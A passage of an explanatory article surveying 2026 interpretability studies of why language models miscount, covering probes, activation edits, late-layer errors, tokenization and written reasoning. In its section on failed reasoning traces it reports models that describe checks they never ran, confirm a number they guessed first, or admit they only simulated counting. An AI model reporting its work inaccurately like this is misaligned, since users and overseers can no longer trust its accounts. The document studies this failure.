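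Gurnee and colleagues confirmed through interventions that the model uses this curve. When they replaced the part of the vectors that represented 42 characters with the average for another count, the model's line-break prediction changed accordingly. Removing the six dimensions from an early layer mainly harmed predictions where the next token was a line break. They also inserted "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. Some counting heads then attended to these symbols as well as the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the next line break correctly.

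Line breaking requires less precision than counting letters. Probes of an early layer were typically off by about five characters, but an error that size matters only when the next word is close to the limit of what fits. The count also restarts on every line, after at most 150 characters in these tests, or roughly 40 tokens. A row of a's has no line breaks where the count can restart, and the model must give the exact total.

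Open models have similar curves. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) reports that linear probes explained 79% to 87% of the variation in line position in three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, but only 36% in GPT-2. The largest GPT-2 model predicted 20% of line breaks correctly, compared with 64% for the smaller Pythia 410M. Sinii and Balagansky attribute the gap mainly to training text. They did not test whether the models use the line-position information.

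### Higher counts lie closer together

*Count Me If You Can* (Bai and Mehrotra, ICML 2026) found that two models with about 30 billion parameters represent small counts with clearly separated vectors, while their vectors for high counts are crowded together. The average vectors for neighboring high counts were three to six times closer than those for neighboring low counts.

The other studies show a similar pattern. Hasani and colleagues describe the spacing in Qwen2.5 as roughly logarithmic. On a logarithmic scale, 50 and 51 are about a fifth as far apart as 10 and 11. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the internal features that respond to particular line positions cover wider ranges as the line gets longer.

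Crowding can cause a steep loss of accuracy even if it develops gradually. Suppose the vectors vary randomly with a standard deviation of one sixth of the distance between two low counts. This variation would push a vector past the midpoint towards a particular neighbor about 0.1% of the time:

| Distance between neighboring counts | Chance of crossing one midpoint |
|---|---|
| Original distance | 0.1% |
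| Three times closer | 16% |
| Six times closer | 31% |

Such mix-ups would produce answers that are off by one or two. They don't explain why many models give a round number or miss by exactly 100, so those errors must have another cause.

### Changing the count in six larger models

Dai and Fan looked for the count in six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters by fitting linear probes to the vector at the final prompt token in four layers of each model. For counts below a model's capacity, the probes could recover the count in all four layers. The rounded readings were most accurate in early layers, where they matched the true count 69% to 96% of the time. By the last layer, accuracy had fallen by 20 to 50 percentage points.

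Changing the vector along the probe's direction at the final token had almost no effect on the answer. A probe can therefore find a direction that closely tracks the count even though the model doesn't use that direction at that point. However, replacing the whole last-layer vector with one from a prompt with a different count made the model output the first token of that prompt's answer.

The researchers then shifted the count at the items themselves. They recorded how the vectors changed from one item to the next, then used those changes to edit the vector of every item from a chosen point onward, as if the item came several places earlier or later. As a control, they made a random change of the same size. The table shows how much the answer changed for each place shifted, in the layer where the edit had the largest effect.

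| Model | Layer | Change in answer per item | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 14 of 30 | 0.52 | −0.24 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 24 | 0.43 | −0.07 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17 of 36 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 12 of 52 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 of 80 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 19 of 40 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In Gemma 4, a shift of four items moved the answer by about two. The first three models clearly use the count stored at the items, though not only the part that the edit changed. The other three may read it in layers that the experiment did not cover or in another form. Beyond each model's capacity, the same edit moved the answer by at most 0.1 per item.

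The effect appeared only in middle layers. After an edit in an early layer, the model could still recompute the count from the text, and by the late layers it had already passed the information on. Dai and Fan had seen the same order in Gemma 3 27B in the first version of their study. Replacing the items' vectors changed the answer around layer 31 of 62, while replacing only the final token's vector changed it from about layer 51.

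Hasani and colleagues also shifted the count by adding the average difference between two list positions to an item's vectors. Differences calculated from lists of fruits also worked on lists of animals. But their edits covered layers 21 to 26 of 28, later than the layers that responded in the larger models. The studies agree that the count builds up at the items before it reaches the final token, but they differ on how late in the network a change at the items can still affect the answer.

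### Carrying a count from one sequence to another

Dai and Fan also transplanted the vectors at the last eight to twelve items of one sequence into a sequence of a different length. Suppose they replace the vectors at the end of a row of 20 letters with those from the end of a row of 26, then add five more letters. A model that counts the text should answer 25, while one that continues from the transplanted count should answer 31.

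The answer matched the transplanted count exactly in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for Gemma 4 26B and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. Writing a sequence's own vectors back into it changed nothing. In gpt-oss-20b, replacing four or fewer items had no effect, and the edit worked only if it began at layer 8 of 24 or earlier.

Hasani and colleagues needed only two items to carry a count forward, but their lists had at most nine. In both studies, the count is spread over the most recent items. It is also tied to position, so the models do not store an abstract number that works equally well anywhere in the text. Gemma 4 gave the exact expected answer in all nine cases where the transplanted count was no higher than that of the original text, and in none of the eleven where it was higher. Placing the two sequences' items at similar positions in the prompt made the transplant more reliable.

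The same method also changed the model's answers on a task without counting. The researchers gave Gemma 4 a text about objects that swapped places, then transplanted vectors from a version with a different first swap. The model then placed the affected objects where they would have been in the other version 28% to 59% of the time, compared with 13% to 39% without a real transplant. It still reported the first swap in the text correctly every time. The recent tokens therefore carry information about the current state of the task, which need not be a number.

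### Fingers or a running summary

Dai and Fan have changed their explanation of the limit. Gemma 3 27B made its first error at 27 items and soon began to repeat answers such as 60 and 100. Probes tracked its count closely until the errors began, and then the orderly pattern disappeared. Dai and Fan concluded that the model had a finite number of count-like internal states and had run out of them.

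The six newer models fit this pattern less well. Just beyond their capacities, the probe reading in the earliest layer tested still rose by 0.3 to 0.5 per added item in five models, and by 0.06 in gpt-oss-20b. In the last layer, it fell by 0.3 to 1.7 per added item in all six. Early layers therefore still contain some information about the size of the count, although the probes no longer give the exact number.

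The fall in the last layer is harder to interpret because the researchers fitted these probes only to lengths below each model's capacity. If the counts lie on a curve, their projection onto a probe's direction can rise along one stretch and fall along the next, even if the vectors still differ. This may be why Bai and Mehrotra reach a more optimistic conclusion, since the count remained linearly recoverable in their two models when the model answered incorrectly. Venkatesh also found readable counts in smaller models, where a late MLP overwrites them.

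A fixed number of internal counting states also wouldn't explain why a different separator can change the same model's counting capacity severalfold, or why some wrong answers still rise by one with each added letter.

In the current version of their paper, Dai and Fan propose that counting depends on a broader ability they call task modeling, which means keeping a running summary that every step contributes to and no single token records. On this view, a language model that can write down its current state may not need such a summary, but notes help little when the letters are identical. The experiment with swapped objects supports the idea that similar internal states serve different tasks, but it covers only one language model.

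Dai and Fan also compared counting capacity with the time horizon, a measure from the research organization METR of how long a task a model can complete. The two were strongly related across 24 models, even after adjusting for general capability (partial correlation 0.74). Adding counting capacity to a general capability score increased the explained share of variation in the time horizon by an estimated 6 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −24 to 30, so it is uncertain whether capacity improves predictions. Dai and Fan present task modeling as a hypothesis and do not claim that a model must count well to complete long tasks.

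## Why a count that can be read inside does not reach the answer

When Llama 3.2 1B is asked how often "apple" appears in a list of ten apples, it outputs 8, although a linear probe recovers almost exactly 10 from its internal vectors. Several studies from 2026 report similar mismatches and conclude that models form the right count but fail to carry it through the last layers to the output. If so, sharper attention would not fix these errors, but a small change near the output might.

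### Fixed wrong answers

Venkatesh gave five small models lists of ten words separated by spaces. In one version, "banana" replaced one "apple", so the right answer was 9. Each model gave the same answer in all ten repetitions of a prompt.

| Model | Ten apples | Ten apples with commas | Nine apples, one banana | Ten different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
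| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

The wrong answers barely change as the list gets longer. Llama 3.2 3B keeps answering 14 as the list grows past ten apples, and its answers start to rise only beyond about 30 apples.

The models' answers depend on the format of the prompt. Separating the repeated word "apple" with commas instead of spaces corrected two of the three models that had miscounted it. The third, Llama 3.2 1B, still answered 8, and with commas it also miscounted ten different words that it had counted correctly with spaces. Llama 3.2 3B counted ten apples correctly with two of five wordings of the question. The repeated token also mattered. Llama 3.2 1B counted ten 1s and ten 0s correctly, but answered 8 for ten copies of "apple", "cat", "the", "a" or "X".

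All five models got the banana list wrong. Qwen2.5 3B answered 10, as if the banana were another apple. Yet in 10 of the model's 36 layers, the banana received two to four times as much attention as an apple. When Venkatesh moved the banana through the list, the answer differed from 10 at only three positions, all in the second half. The extra attention was evidently not enough to change the count.

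Attention also does not explain the errors on ten apples. The average entropy of attention over the ten words alone was 2.05 to 2.17 in the models that miscounted and 2.04 to 2.13 in those that counted correctly. Perfectly even attention would give ln 10 ≈ 2.30. The models that miscounted therefore spread their attention over the list about as evenly as the others, with no sign of an attention sink among the apples.

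### A late layer that changes the number

Venkatesh rates the probes by R², the share of the variation in the true count that their predictions account for. R² was between 0.95 and 0.997 in the layers where the wrong answers formed.

The logit lens shows that in each failing model, an MLP 85 to 93% of the way through the network made the wrong number score highest. In Llama 3.2 1B, the highest-scoring number was 12 before the MLP in layer 14 of 16 and 8 after it. In Llama 3.2 3B, an MLP in layer 22 of 28 changed the highest-scoring number to 14, layer 24 changed it back to 10, and the MLP in layer 26 changed it to 14 again.

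The readings support only part of Venkatesh's conclusion that the MLP overwrites a correct count. Before the MLP, the leading number in Llama 3.2 1B was 12 at every tested length from 8 to 15. In Llama 3.2 3B, it was 10 for lists of 10, 11 and 12 apples. So the numbers the MLPs replaced did not follow the list's length either. A probe could find the count in the vector, but the earlier layers had not turned it into a candidate answer.

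Ablation points the same way. With the MLP's output set to zero, Llama 3.2 1B still answered 8 for lists of 9 to 11 apples and switched to 16 for lists of 12 and 15. It also began to answer 7 for eight apples, which it had counted correctly. In Llama 3.2 3B, Venkatesh replaced the MLP's output with its average on lists of ten different words, which worked better:

| Apples in the list | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
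|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with the MLP's output replaced | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

This MLP clearly contributes to the error, but removing its effect leaves an approximate count rather than an exact one.

### Seven models, several kinds of error

If one shared weakness caused counting errors, different models should fail in similar ways. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) tested this in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* by giving seven models the same 1,300 prompts. Each prompt contained a list of 3 to 15 items in brackets and asked how many there were. The items were common English words, rare English words, words from one other language, words from several languages, or random strings such as "88h8jc".

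The table's second column gives accuracy on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items minus accuracy on lists of 11, 13 and 15, in percentage points, across all kinds of items. The next two columns describe the wrong answers for common words. R1-Distill is a version of Qwen2.5 32B that DeepSeek trained to reason in writing.

| Model | Even minus odd | Wrong answers that were too low | Most common wrong answers | Accuracy, common words | Accuracy, random strings |
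|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | +40 | 46% | 12, 14, 8 | 70% | 92% |
| R1-Distill 32B | +39 | 92% | 12, 6, 8 | 45% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +36 | 75% | 12, 13, 8 | 58% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 27B | +24 | 94% | 10, 11, 12 | 38% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +10 | 11% | 13, 14, 15 | 86% | 93% |
| OLMo 2 32B | +5 | 95% | 11, 8, 9 | 30% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −24 | 99% | 11, 10, 12 | 43% | 54% |

Qwen2.5 32B often answers with an even number when the right answer is odd. It counted every list of ten common words correctly but only 5% of lists of eleven, for which it usually answered 12. Its accuracy was 75% at twelve words, 25% at thirteen, 85% at fourteen and zero at fifteen. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, tends to answer with one of a few mid-sized numbers, and Llama 3.1 70B almost always undercounts.

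Dispersion and representational collapse both get worse with length, so neither can explain why a model fails at eleven items and succeeds at twelve. A learned preference for certain numbers fits this pattern better. Qwen2.5 32B already had a preference for even numbers before the training that made it a chat model, with a gap of 47 points on common words. That training widened the gap to 77 points. Ait Hou and colleagues could not trace such preferences to the training data. The preferences also differ within a model family, since Gemma 2 9B lacks the larger Gemma's preference for even numbers.

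The researchers then fitted probes to the last layer's vector at the position where the answer begins. When the models answered wrongly, the probes' rounded estimates still matched the true count in 85 to 96% of cases. Probes fitted to shuffled counts were right about 7% of the time, and a guesser who always chose the most common count among the errors would have been right 11 to 26% of the time.

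This evidence is weaker for the Qwen models because they write 11 and 12 as two tokens each, both starting with "1". At the position that the probe examines, the model has not yet made its mistake. Ait Hou and colleagues therefore also supplied the "1" and looked at the next digit. For a list of eleven items, Qwen2.5 32B gave the wrong digit, "2", a probability of 0.885 and the right digit, "1", only 0.111. In a sample of such errors from two Qwen models and Gemma 2 27B, the logit lens showed the right digit ahead in the middle layers and the wrong one ahead only late in the network. This supports the idea of a late failure more directly than the probes do.

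### Trying to reverse the late change

If a late MLP pushes the answer in the wrong direction, reversing the MLP's output might correct the answer. Ait Hou and colleagues multiplied the output of one late MLP at a time by −0.5, which reverses its direction and halves its size. In a first trial with eight errors per model, doing this at the best layer fixed six errors in Qwen2.5 32B and about 69% in Gemma 2 27B.

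Choosing the best of many layers using only eight examples exaggerates the effect, because some layer will do well by chance. The researchers therefore collected more than a hundred errors from each model, all on lists of 11, 13 or 15 common words. They used half of the errors to choose the layer and the other half to test it, repeating this over 20 random splits. The method fixed 20% of errors in Qwen2.5 32B, 25% in Qwen2.5 14B and 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B.

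In Qwen2.5 32B, this intervention on the MLP fixed 84 wrong answers but broke 182 correct ones. Milder changes to the MLP's output raised accuracy on even-length lists from 75.5% to 86.5% but lowered it on odd-length lists from 65.3% to 58.1%. The MLP seems to affect which numbers the model tends to output, so adjusting it replaces one kind of error with another.

Another method changes the residual stream directly by adding a multiple of the difference between the average vectors for the right count and the wrong answer, so it requires knowing the right count in advance. This fixed 28 to 43% of the errors in the three models, but on a sample of lists that Gemma 2 27B had counted correctly, it reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 35%.

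### The tokenization explanation

Venkatesh's models miscounted ten apples even though every apple was exactly one token, so their errors cannot be explained by the common account that the number of tokens can differ from the number of items. The random strings used by Ait Hou and colleagues provide a broader test because they take about four times as many tokens per item as common words. One list of eleven strings came to 49 tokens in Qwen's tokenizer, compared with 11 for a list of eleven common words. All seven models counted the random strings more accurately than common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points. If splitting items caused the errors, the random strings should have been the hardest to count.

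The comparison does not isolate the effect of tokenization, because random strings also differ more from each other than common words do. This may make them easier for models to distinguish, which could outweigh any harm from the extra tokens. But the comparison does rule out the simple prediction that more tokens per item make counting harder.

A further test gives only weak evidence that Qwen2.5 32B counts items rather than space-separated words. The researchers put one two-word name, such as "new york", in each list. When the number of items was even, the model gave that number 65 to 78% of the time and the number of words at most 12.5% of the time. But the number of words was always one higher, and therefore odd, so a model with a strong bias toward even numbers would produce the same result without distinguishing items from words. With eleven items, the model answered 12 in 85% of cases,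 which matches both the number of words and a bias toward even numbers.

Tokenization is a more plausible cause when the task is to count letters inside a word, because the letters are not separate in the input. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models were right about a third of the time, the rate expected from random guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while the Llama models gave each of the three answers almost equally often.

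Probes could still recover the letter counts from the vectors. In Qwen2.5 3B, they were more than 90% accurate for single tokens in the early layers and reliably above 80% at the end of the word. The test words were not in the probes' training data, so the probes could not have memorized the answers. The models had evidently learned a lot about how their tokens are spelled, so the fact that tokens hide their letters does not by itself explain why the models' answers were no better than guessing.

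Probe accuracy was consistently below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so some of the information fails to reach that position in usable form. Datta and colleagues attribute a further loss to the last layers. In logit lens measurements, the final layer of Qwen2.5 3B shifted about 17 percentage points of probability from the right answer towards the one the model gave, 9 from attention and 8 from the MLP. In Llama 3.2 3B, the final MLP shifted about 7.5 points.

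They describe this late shift as active suppression of the right answer, but they measured it only on prompts that the models got wrong. Qwen2.5 3B almost always answers 1, so a last layer that raised the score of "1" on every prompt, regardless of the correct count, would produce the same measurement. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions showed the same shift.

### When the count does not line up with the digits

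Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, proposes a geometric reason for the failure. The unembedding has one row of numbers, $w_k$, for each token $k$, and the token's score is the dot product of that row with the final vector. Suppose the vector moves a distance $t$ in the direction that a probe uses to read the count. The score of digit $k$ then changes by

$$t\,\lVert w_k \rVert \cos\theta_k$$

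where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the row and the probe's direction. If the two are perpendicular, the cosine is zero, and a change in the count has no effect on the digit's score.

Garcia tested this mainly on Qwen3 8B, using passages that mention several animals and questions such as "How many cats are in the passage?" Probes predicted the counts with an R² above 0.99. The cosines between the probes' directions and the rows for number tokens were at most 0.032 in absolute value and averaged 0.016, about the same as for random directions. Garcia suggests that digits in training text appear mostly in places such as dates and numbered lists, so training does little to align their rows with counts.

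Other results in the same study weaken this explanation. On more natural prompts, such as short stories and recipes, Qwen3 8B counted correctly 88.7% of the time, yet the average cosine was still only 0.015. The model can therefore count well even when the probe direction is nearly perpendicular to the digit rows, presumably because later steps can convert the count into another form. The result also depends on how one defines the direction. Using the difference between the average vectors for different counts gave a cosine of 0.038, about three times the random level.

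To test the idea, Garcia retrained only the nine rows for the digits 1 to 9, a total of 36,864 parameters. When the model could choose only among these digits, its accuracy rose from 13.7% to 60.7% on the animal passages and from 57.7% to 99.2% on list lengths. But when it could write freely, it answered none of the animal questions correctly. It tended to start with a phrase such as "Let's see, I need to count", and changing the digit rows cannot prevent that. In all 600 tests of the original model, a token other than a digit had the highest score, so some of the apparent counting failures were replies that did not start with a number.

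The proposed fix for ordinary use is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small additions to a model's existing matrices. Garcia applied it to the query and value matrices, using examples of counting and addition. Averaged over five training runs, the adapted model answered 83.1% of questions correctly when it wrote freely. Three runs trained only on the animal questions reached 94.5% to 97%.

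This shows that a modest amount of training can teach the task, but it does not show that the failure came from a misalignment that only attention can correct. In a separate comparison with one run per method, LoRA on the MLPs reached 96%, while LoRA on the queries and values reached 63.5%. The training may also have improved the count itself or taught the model to answer in the expected format. The counts only went up to nine, so the experiment gives no reason to expect a similar gain on rows of a hundred letters.

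### What a probe can and cannot show

A successful probe shows only that a vector contains enough information to work out the count. The probe learned from labeled examples how to convert the vector into a count. The model may never have learned that conversion, or may have learned it only for some formats.

In Venkatesh's results, probe scores are only loosely related to performance. The last-layer R² was 0.93 in Llama 3.2 3B, which miscounts ten apples, but 0.86 and 0.84 in the two larger Qwen models, which count them correctly. For counts from 3 to 15, an R² of 0.84 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.5. These Qwen models must therefore be using information that the probe does not capture well.

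Changing a vector is a better test of whether a model uses what the probe finds. Dai and Fan found almost no effect when they moved the final token's vector along a probe's direction. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports that the same kind of change, when moderate, raised the accuracy of InternVL2-1B, a small model that reads images, by about 6 to 8 percentage points on two sets of synthetic images. These gains are evidence that the probe's direction affects the answer, but most of the errors remained.

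A probe may also measure something that varies with the count, such as the length of the input. In *RepProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) separated count from duration with synthetic videos, all lasting four seconds, in which a shape repeats a change such as a flash or a bounce 1 to 20 times. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B was within one of the right count for 17.5% of the videos, while a probe on its last layer was within one for 92.5%. When they restricted the model to number words from "one" to "twenty", it settled on "fifteen".

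Even this probe may not have found a count. The model received 16 frames per video, and a complete flash needs at least two, one with the shape and one without, so the frames could show at most eight flashes. Yet the probe was within one of the correct count for 93.5% of the videos with 14 to 20 repetitions. It probably relied on patterns in the sampled frames that vary with the count. Khoshnoodi and Bargal also tested real exercise videos, where the gap between the model's answers and the probe's was smaller. The model was within one for 24.2% of them and the probe for 44.7%.

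Probes can fail completely outside the range of counts used to fit them. Ait Hou and colleagues fitted probes to lists of 3 to 10 items and applied them to lists of 11 to 15. The predictions averaged about 9.9 at every length, and none rounded to the right number. When the researchers fitted the probe to every length except one between 11 and 14, it was right more than 70% of the time at the missing length. The vectors therefore don't contain a single scale that continues to higher numbers, and a probe that works on short lists can't show whether a model holds an exact count of 200.

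The evidence that models fail at the output stage comes mostly from lists of 3 to 15 items and from models released in 2024 and 2025. Some newer models, including the larger Qwen3.5 models tested in *The Position Curse*, rarely make these errors. At the lengths where larger models lose count, Dai and Fan's probes no longer gave the exact number in any layer they tested. A better output stage could still correct errors caused by a preference for certain numbers, but it cannot distinguish 200 from 201 if earlier layers have already lost the difference.

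## What written reasoning, separators and tools change

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether written reasoning helps language models count. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, found that it raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points when models counted facts scattered through a long text. Dai and Fan found no typical gain when models counted identical letters. The choice of models can't be the whole reason, because at least two models took part in both studies:

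| Model | Scattered facts, correct totals without reasoning | With reasoning | Identical letters, capacity without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 96.5% | 25 | 28 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.8% | 93.1% | 83 | at least 41 |

Reasoning made Gemma 4 much better at one task and apparently worse at the other. This is probably because written steps help most when the model can tie each step to a recognizable place in the text, and a row of identical letters has no such places.

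### Counting records in a long text

Shan and colleagues inserted sentences such as "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86" into essays by the investor Paul Graham, then asked models how many of these records the text contained. Each text was 1,000 to 20,000 tokens long and contained 1 to 20 records, each about a different city. They tested ten models that can switch reasoning on and off, and two pairs of related models in which only one model reasons. Each model answered questions about 30 texts for every combination of record count and text length.

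Without reasoning, the models' median accuracy in texts of only 1,000 tokens fell from 100% for three records to 30% for ten and zero for twenty. Most models in Dai and Fan's survey can count twenty identical letters without reasoning, so much of the difficulty here must come from picking the records out of the surrounding text. With reasoning, average accuracy over all counts and lengths was between 60% and 99%, compared with 18% to 55% without it.

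Reasoning can also make counting less accurate. When a text of 100,000 tokens contained a single record, Qwen3 32B gave the right total for 22 of 30 texts without reasoning and 14 of 30 with it. Twelve of the reasoning replies reached the limit of 4,096 output tokens, most of them while repeating phrases.

### How a written list helps

Shan and colleagues examined what reasoning changes inside Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, using texts of about 10,000 tokens. With reasoning off, certain attention heads spread their attention over most of the records just before the model answers. With reasoning on, the model usually lists the records in order, and before each new entry, certain heads attend mainly to the next record in the text. In one example with ten records, one head gave the next record about 90% of the attention it gave to all ten.

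The vectors for different running counts also became easier to tell apart. The researchers averaged the vectors for each count from 1 to 10, then assigned each new vector to the count with the nearest average. In Qwen3 8B, this method gave the right count 46% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it. Guessing would give 10%.

The 98% figure makes the result look better than it is, because it comes only from texts for which the model had written a complete, correctly numbered list. The written numbers may have made those vectors easier to classify. In the full sample, the figure rose from 46% to 59% for Qwen and from 40% to 72% for Gemma.

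The researchers used three interventions to test how the models use their lists. In the first, they switched off the attention heads that attend to the next record. This raised the rate of failing to write the next record by 60 percentage points for Qwen and 80 for Gemma. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers raised it by 10 and 7 points. Every final count was wrong with the targeted heads off, but switching off random heads also raised the rate of wrong counts, by 37 points for Qwen and 57 for Gemma.

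The second intervention used lists without numbers. The researchers replaced, for example, the third entry's vectors with those of the fourth. If the model uses these vectors to track how far it has got, it should skip the fourth record and write the fifth. Qwen did this in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21, and both almost always continued correctly with the record after that. However, the vectors contain the city's name as well as any count, so the model may have used the name rather than a count to find its place in the text again.

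In the third experiment, the researchers kept the finished list and erased the model's vectors for the records in the original text. Accuracy stayed at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. When they erased the vectors for the list instead, accuracy fell to 1% and 15%. So once the list is complete, these models take the total from it.

This does not require a special reasoning mode. With reasoning off, but told to write an unnumbered list first, Qwen3 8B listed every record in order and gave the right total for 297 of 300 texts, and Gemma 4 E4B did so for 229. Each text had at most ten records, so the list was short enough to count.

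### How errors add up

Each entry in a written list is another chance to make a mistake. If a model fails at each step with probability $\gamma$, independently of the other steps, its chance of counting $N$ records correctly is

$$P = (1-\gamma)^N$$

If a model has a 2% chance of missing each record, independently of the others, it would count 20 records correctly with probability 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67, so its total would be wrong about a third of the time.

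For immediate answers, Shan and colleagues assume instead that the model forms a noisy estimate and rounds it to a whole number. The estimate has a standard deviation of $N\sigma$, so it becomes less precise as the count grows. Rounding gives the right answer if the estimate is off by less than one half, which happens with probability

$$P = 2\Phi\left(\frac{1}{2N\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares the formulas for $\gamma = 0.02$ and an invented noise level of $\sigma = 0.1$.

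| Records | Written steps | Immediate answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 68% |
| 10 | 82% | 38% |
| 20 | 67% | 20% |

The formula for written steps describes the results fairly well. When the researchers left one count out of the fitting and predicted the median accuracy at that count, the typical error was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 15.2 for the immediate-answer formula. The fitted failure rate per step rises with the length of the text.

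This rate comes from the final answers, since the researchers did not measure failures at individual steps. A good fit therefore doesn't prove that the steps fail independently. The fit is also poor outside its range. For Qwen3 32B, a version fitted to texts of up to 20,000 tokens was typically off by 44 points on texts of 25,000 to 100,000 tokens.

Independent slips would make accuracy fall gradually, so they don't explain why reasoning models lose count so suddenly on identical letters.

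### No typical gain on identical letters

Dai and Fan measured 90 models with reasoning on and off, and checked the number of reasoning tokens to make sure the setting worked. Eight models kept reasoning when it was switched off, and five used no reasoning tokens in either setting. In the other 77, the median change in counting capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many output tokens with reasoning on. For the middle half of these models, the change ranged from a loss of three items to a gain of seven.

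Seven models increased their capacity by more than half. All seven could count at most 36 items without reasoning, and six are DeepSeek models. Two other models lost more than a third of their capacity.

Some of these figures depend on the limit of 8,192 output tokens. In 16 of the 77 models, reasoning used up the limit before wrong answers could determine the capacity. Dai and Fan retested those 16 with a limit four times as high. The table shows some of the results, with "≥" marking lower bounds.

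| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on, 8,192 tokens | Reasoning on, 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | ≥70 | ≥80 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 15 | ≥28 | ≥84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 36 | ≥96 | 121 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76 | ≥56 | 93 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46 | ≥45 | 37 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83 | ≥41 | ≥40 |

The larger limit raised the 16 capacities by a median of about a dozen items. This moved the median change across all 77 models from zero to one item. Capacity rose in 39 models, fell in 28 and stayed the same in 10.

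Ten of the 16 results are still only lower bounds, so the true median could be somewhat higher. Eight models used up all 32,768 tokens recounting sequences of 40 to 100 letters without settling on an answer. Writing out a hundred letters once takes only 300 to 400 tokens, so a shortage of tokens is not the basic problem.

### What models write when they miscount

Dai and Fan also collected the written reasoning behind 697 wrong answers. In 434 of them, the final number doesn't follow from the visible steps. They sorted the failures into four groups:

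| What happens in the written reasoning | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| The model counts its own copy or numbered list, which no longer matches the input | 247 |
| It keeps recounting until its tokens run out, or its result never reaches the reply | 195 |
| It really counts but makes a slip | 151 |
| It names a number first and then confirms it, or describes checks without doing them | 104 |

In the largest group, the model often stops its list at a round number or continues far past the end of the input. One model wrote a list up to 1,000, then wrote that it had only simulated counting. Typical errors include getting the size of the last group wrong, or guessing the number of commas and then correctly adding one.

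Right answers don't always come from the written steps. Of 80 correct answers at lengths beyond a model's capacity, 30 came with no actual counting in the written reasoning. One model stopped its tally at 93 and wrote that it would "settle on 198", which was correct. It may have formed the count internally before or while it wrote. This evidence is limited because some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, and the researchers used a language model to help sort the texts.

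### Tying each step to a place in the text

Dai and Fan propose that written reasoning can extend any running value that the model can name and find again in the input. For example, a model that has written "Seoul, 86" can search the text for that record and continue from there. But if it writes "40" beside one of many identical letters, it can't find that letter again because nothing in the input distinguishes it from the others.

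Tracking objects is a good test of this idea, because the model has to update its answer at every step but can reread each step in the text. In the test, four objects repeatedly swap places and the model has to say where they end up. Reasoning increased the number of swaps the model could follow in 12 of 13 models. The median increase was 4.6-fold, while counting capacity in the same comparison rose only 1.07-fold.

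Reasoning also helped Gemma 4 recover from changes to its internal state. With reasoning on, after the researchers inserted vectors from a different series of swaps into the model, it reread the text and undid the change in 38 of 39 cases.

Claude Sonnet 5 loses count at 89 letters, but it followed a chain of references through 299 links and kept a running total through all 320 changes tested, so the length of the work isn't the obstacle in itself. In both of these longer tasks, every step has its own text. The researchers did not repeat them with reasoning off, so the results don't show how much reasoning contributed.

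Counting letters inside a word also fits the explanation. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites two earlier studies that attribute reliable letter counting to explicit reasoning rather than to larger models or fine-tuning. Spelling out "strawberry" gives each "r" a different pair of neighbors, so the model can tell the three apart.

Listing items before answering can help a model count them, even when the listed items repeat. Shan and colleagues trained two small transformers to count how often any of three target letters appeared among 256 shuffled characters. One learned to list the matching letters before answering, without numbering them, and reached 95% accuracy. The other answered at once and reached 21%. The list entries often repeated, as in "w, w, k, k, w, w, b", but different characters surrounded each letter in the input. The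 result comes from one training run per model and at most ten matches.

The DeepSeek models' gains are harder to explain because they occurred on identical letters. DeepSeek V3.2 went from 12 items to at least 80, so written steps can help even without landmarks. Dai and Fan suggest that reasoning provides a second way of counting with its own limit. Reasoning would then help models that count poorly without it and do little for those that already count further than the written method allows.

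Claude Sonnet 5 can copy more than 400 identical letters exactly, so it should be able to count far beyond 89 by numbering each letter as it copies. It is unclear why it doesn't, but the numbers may disrupt the copying because the written text would no longer match the input. Neither study tested the landmark explanation directly, which would require comparing identical and distinct items in otherwise similar lists, with reasoning on and off.

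### Adding separators or splitting the input

One can try to break up a run of repeated tokens with separators. Barbero and colleagues asked Gemma 7B to copy a long row of ones and compared its final vectors for rows that differed by one digit. Without separators, the vectors became nearly identical as the rows grew. With a comma after every third digit, as in "111,111,111", the vectors stayed clearly different.

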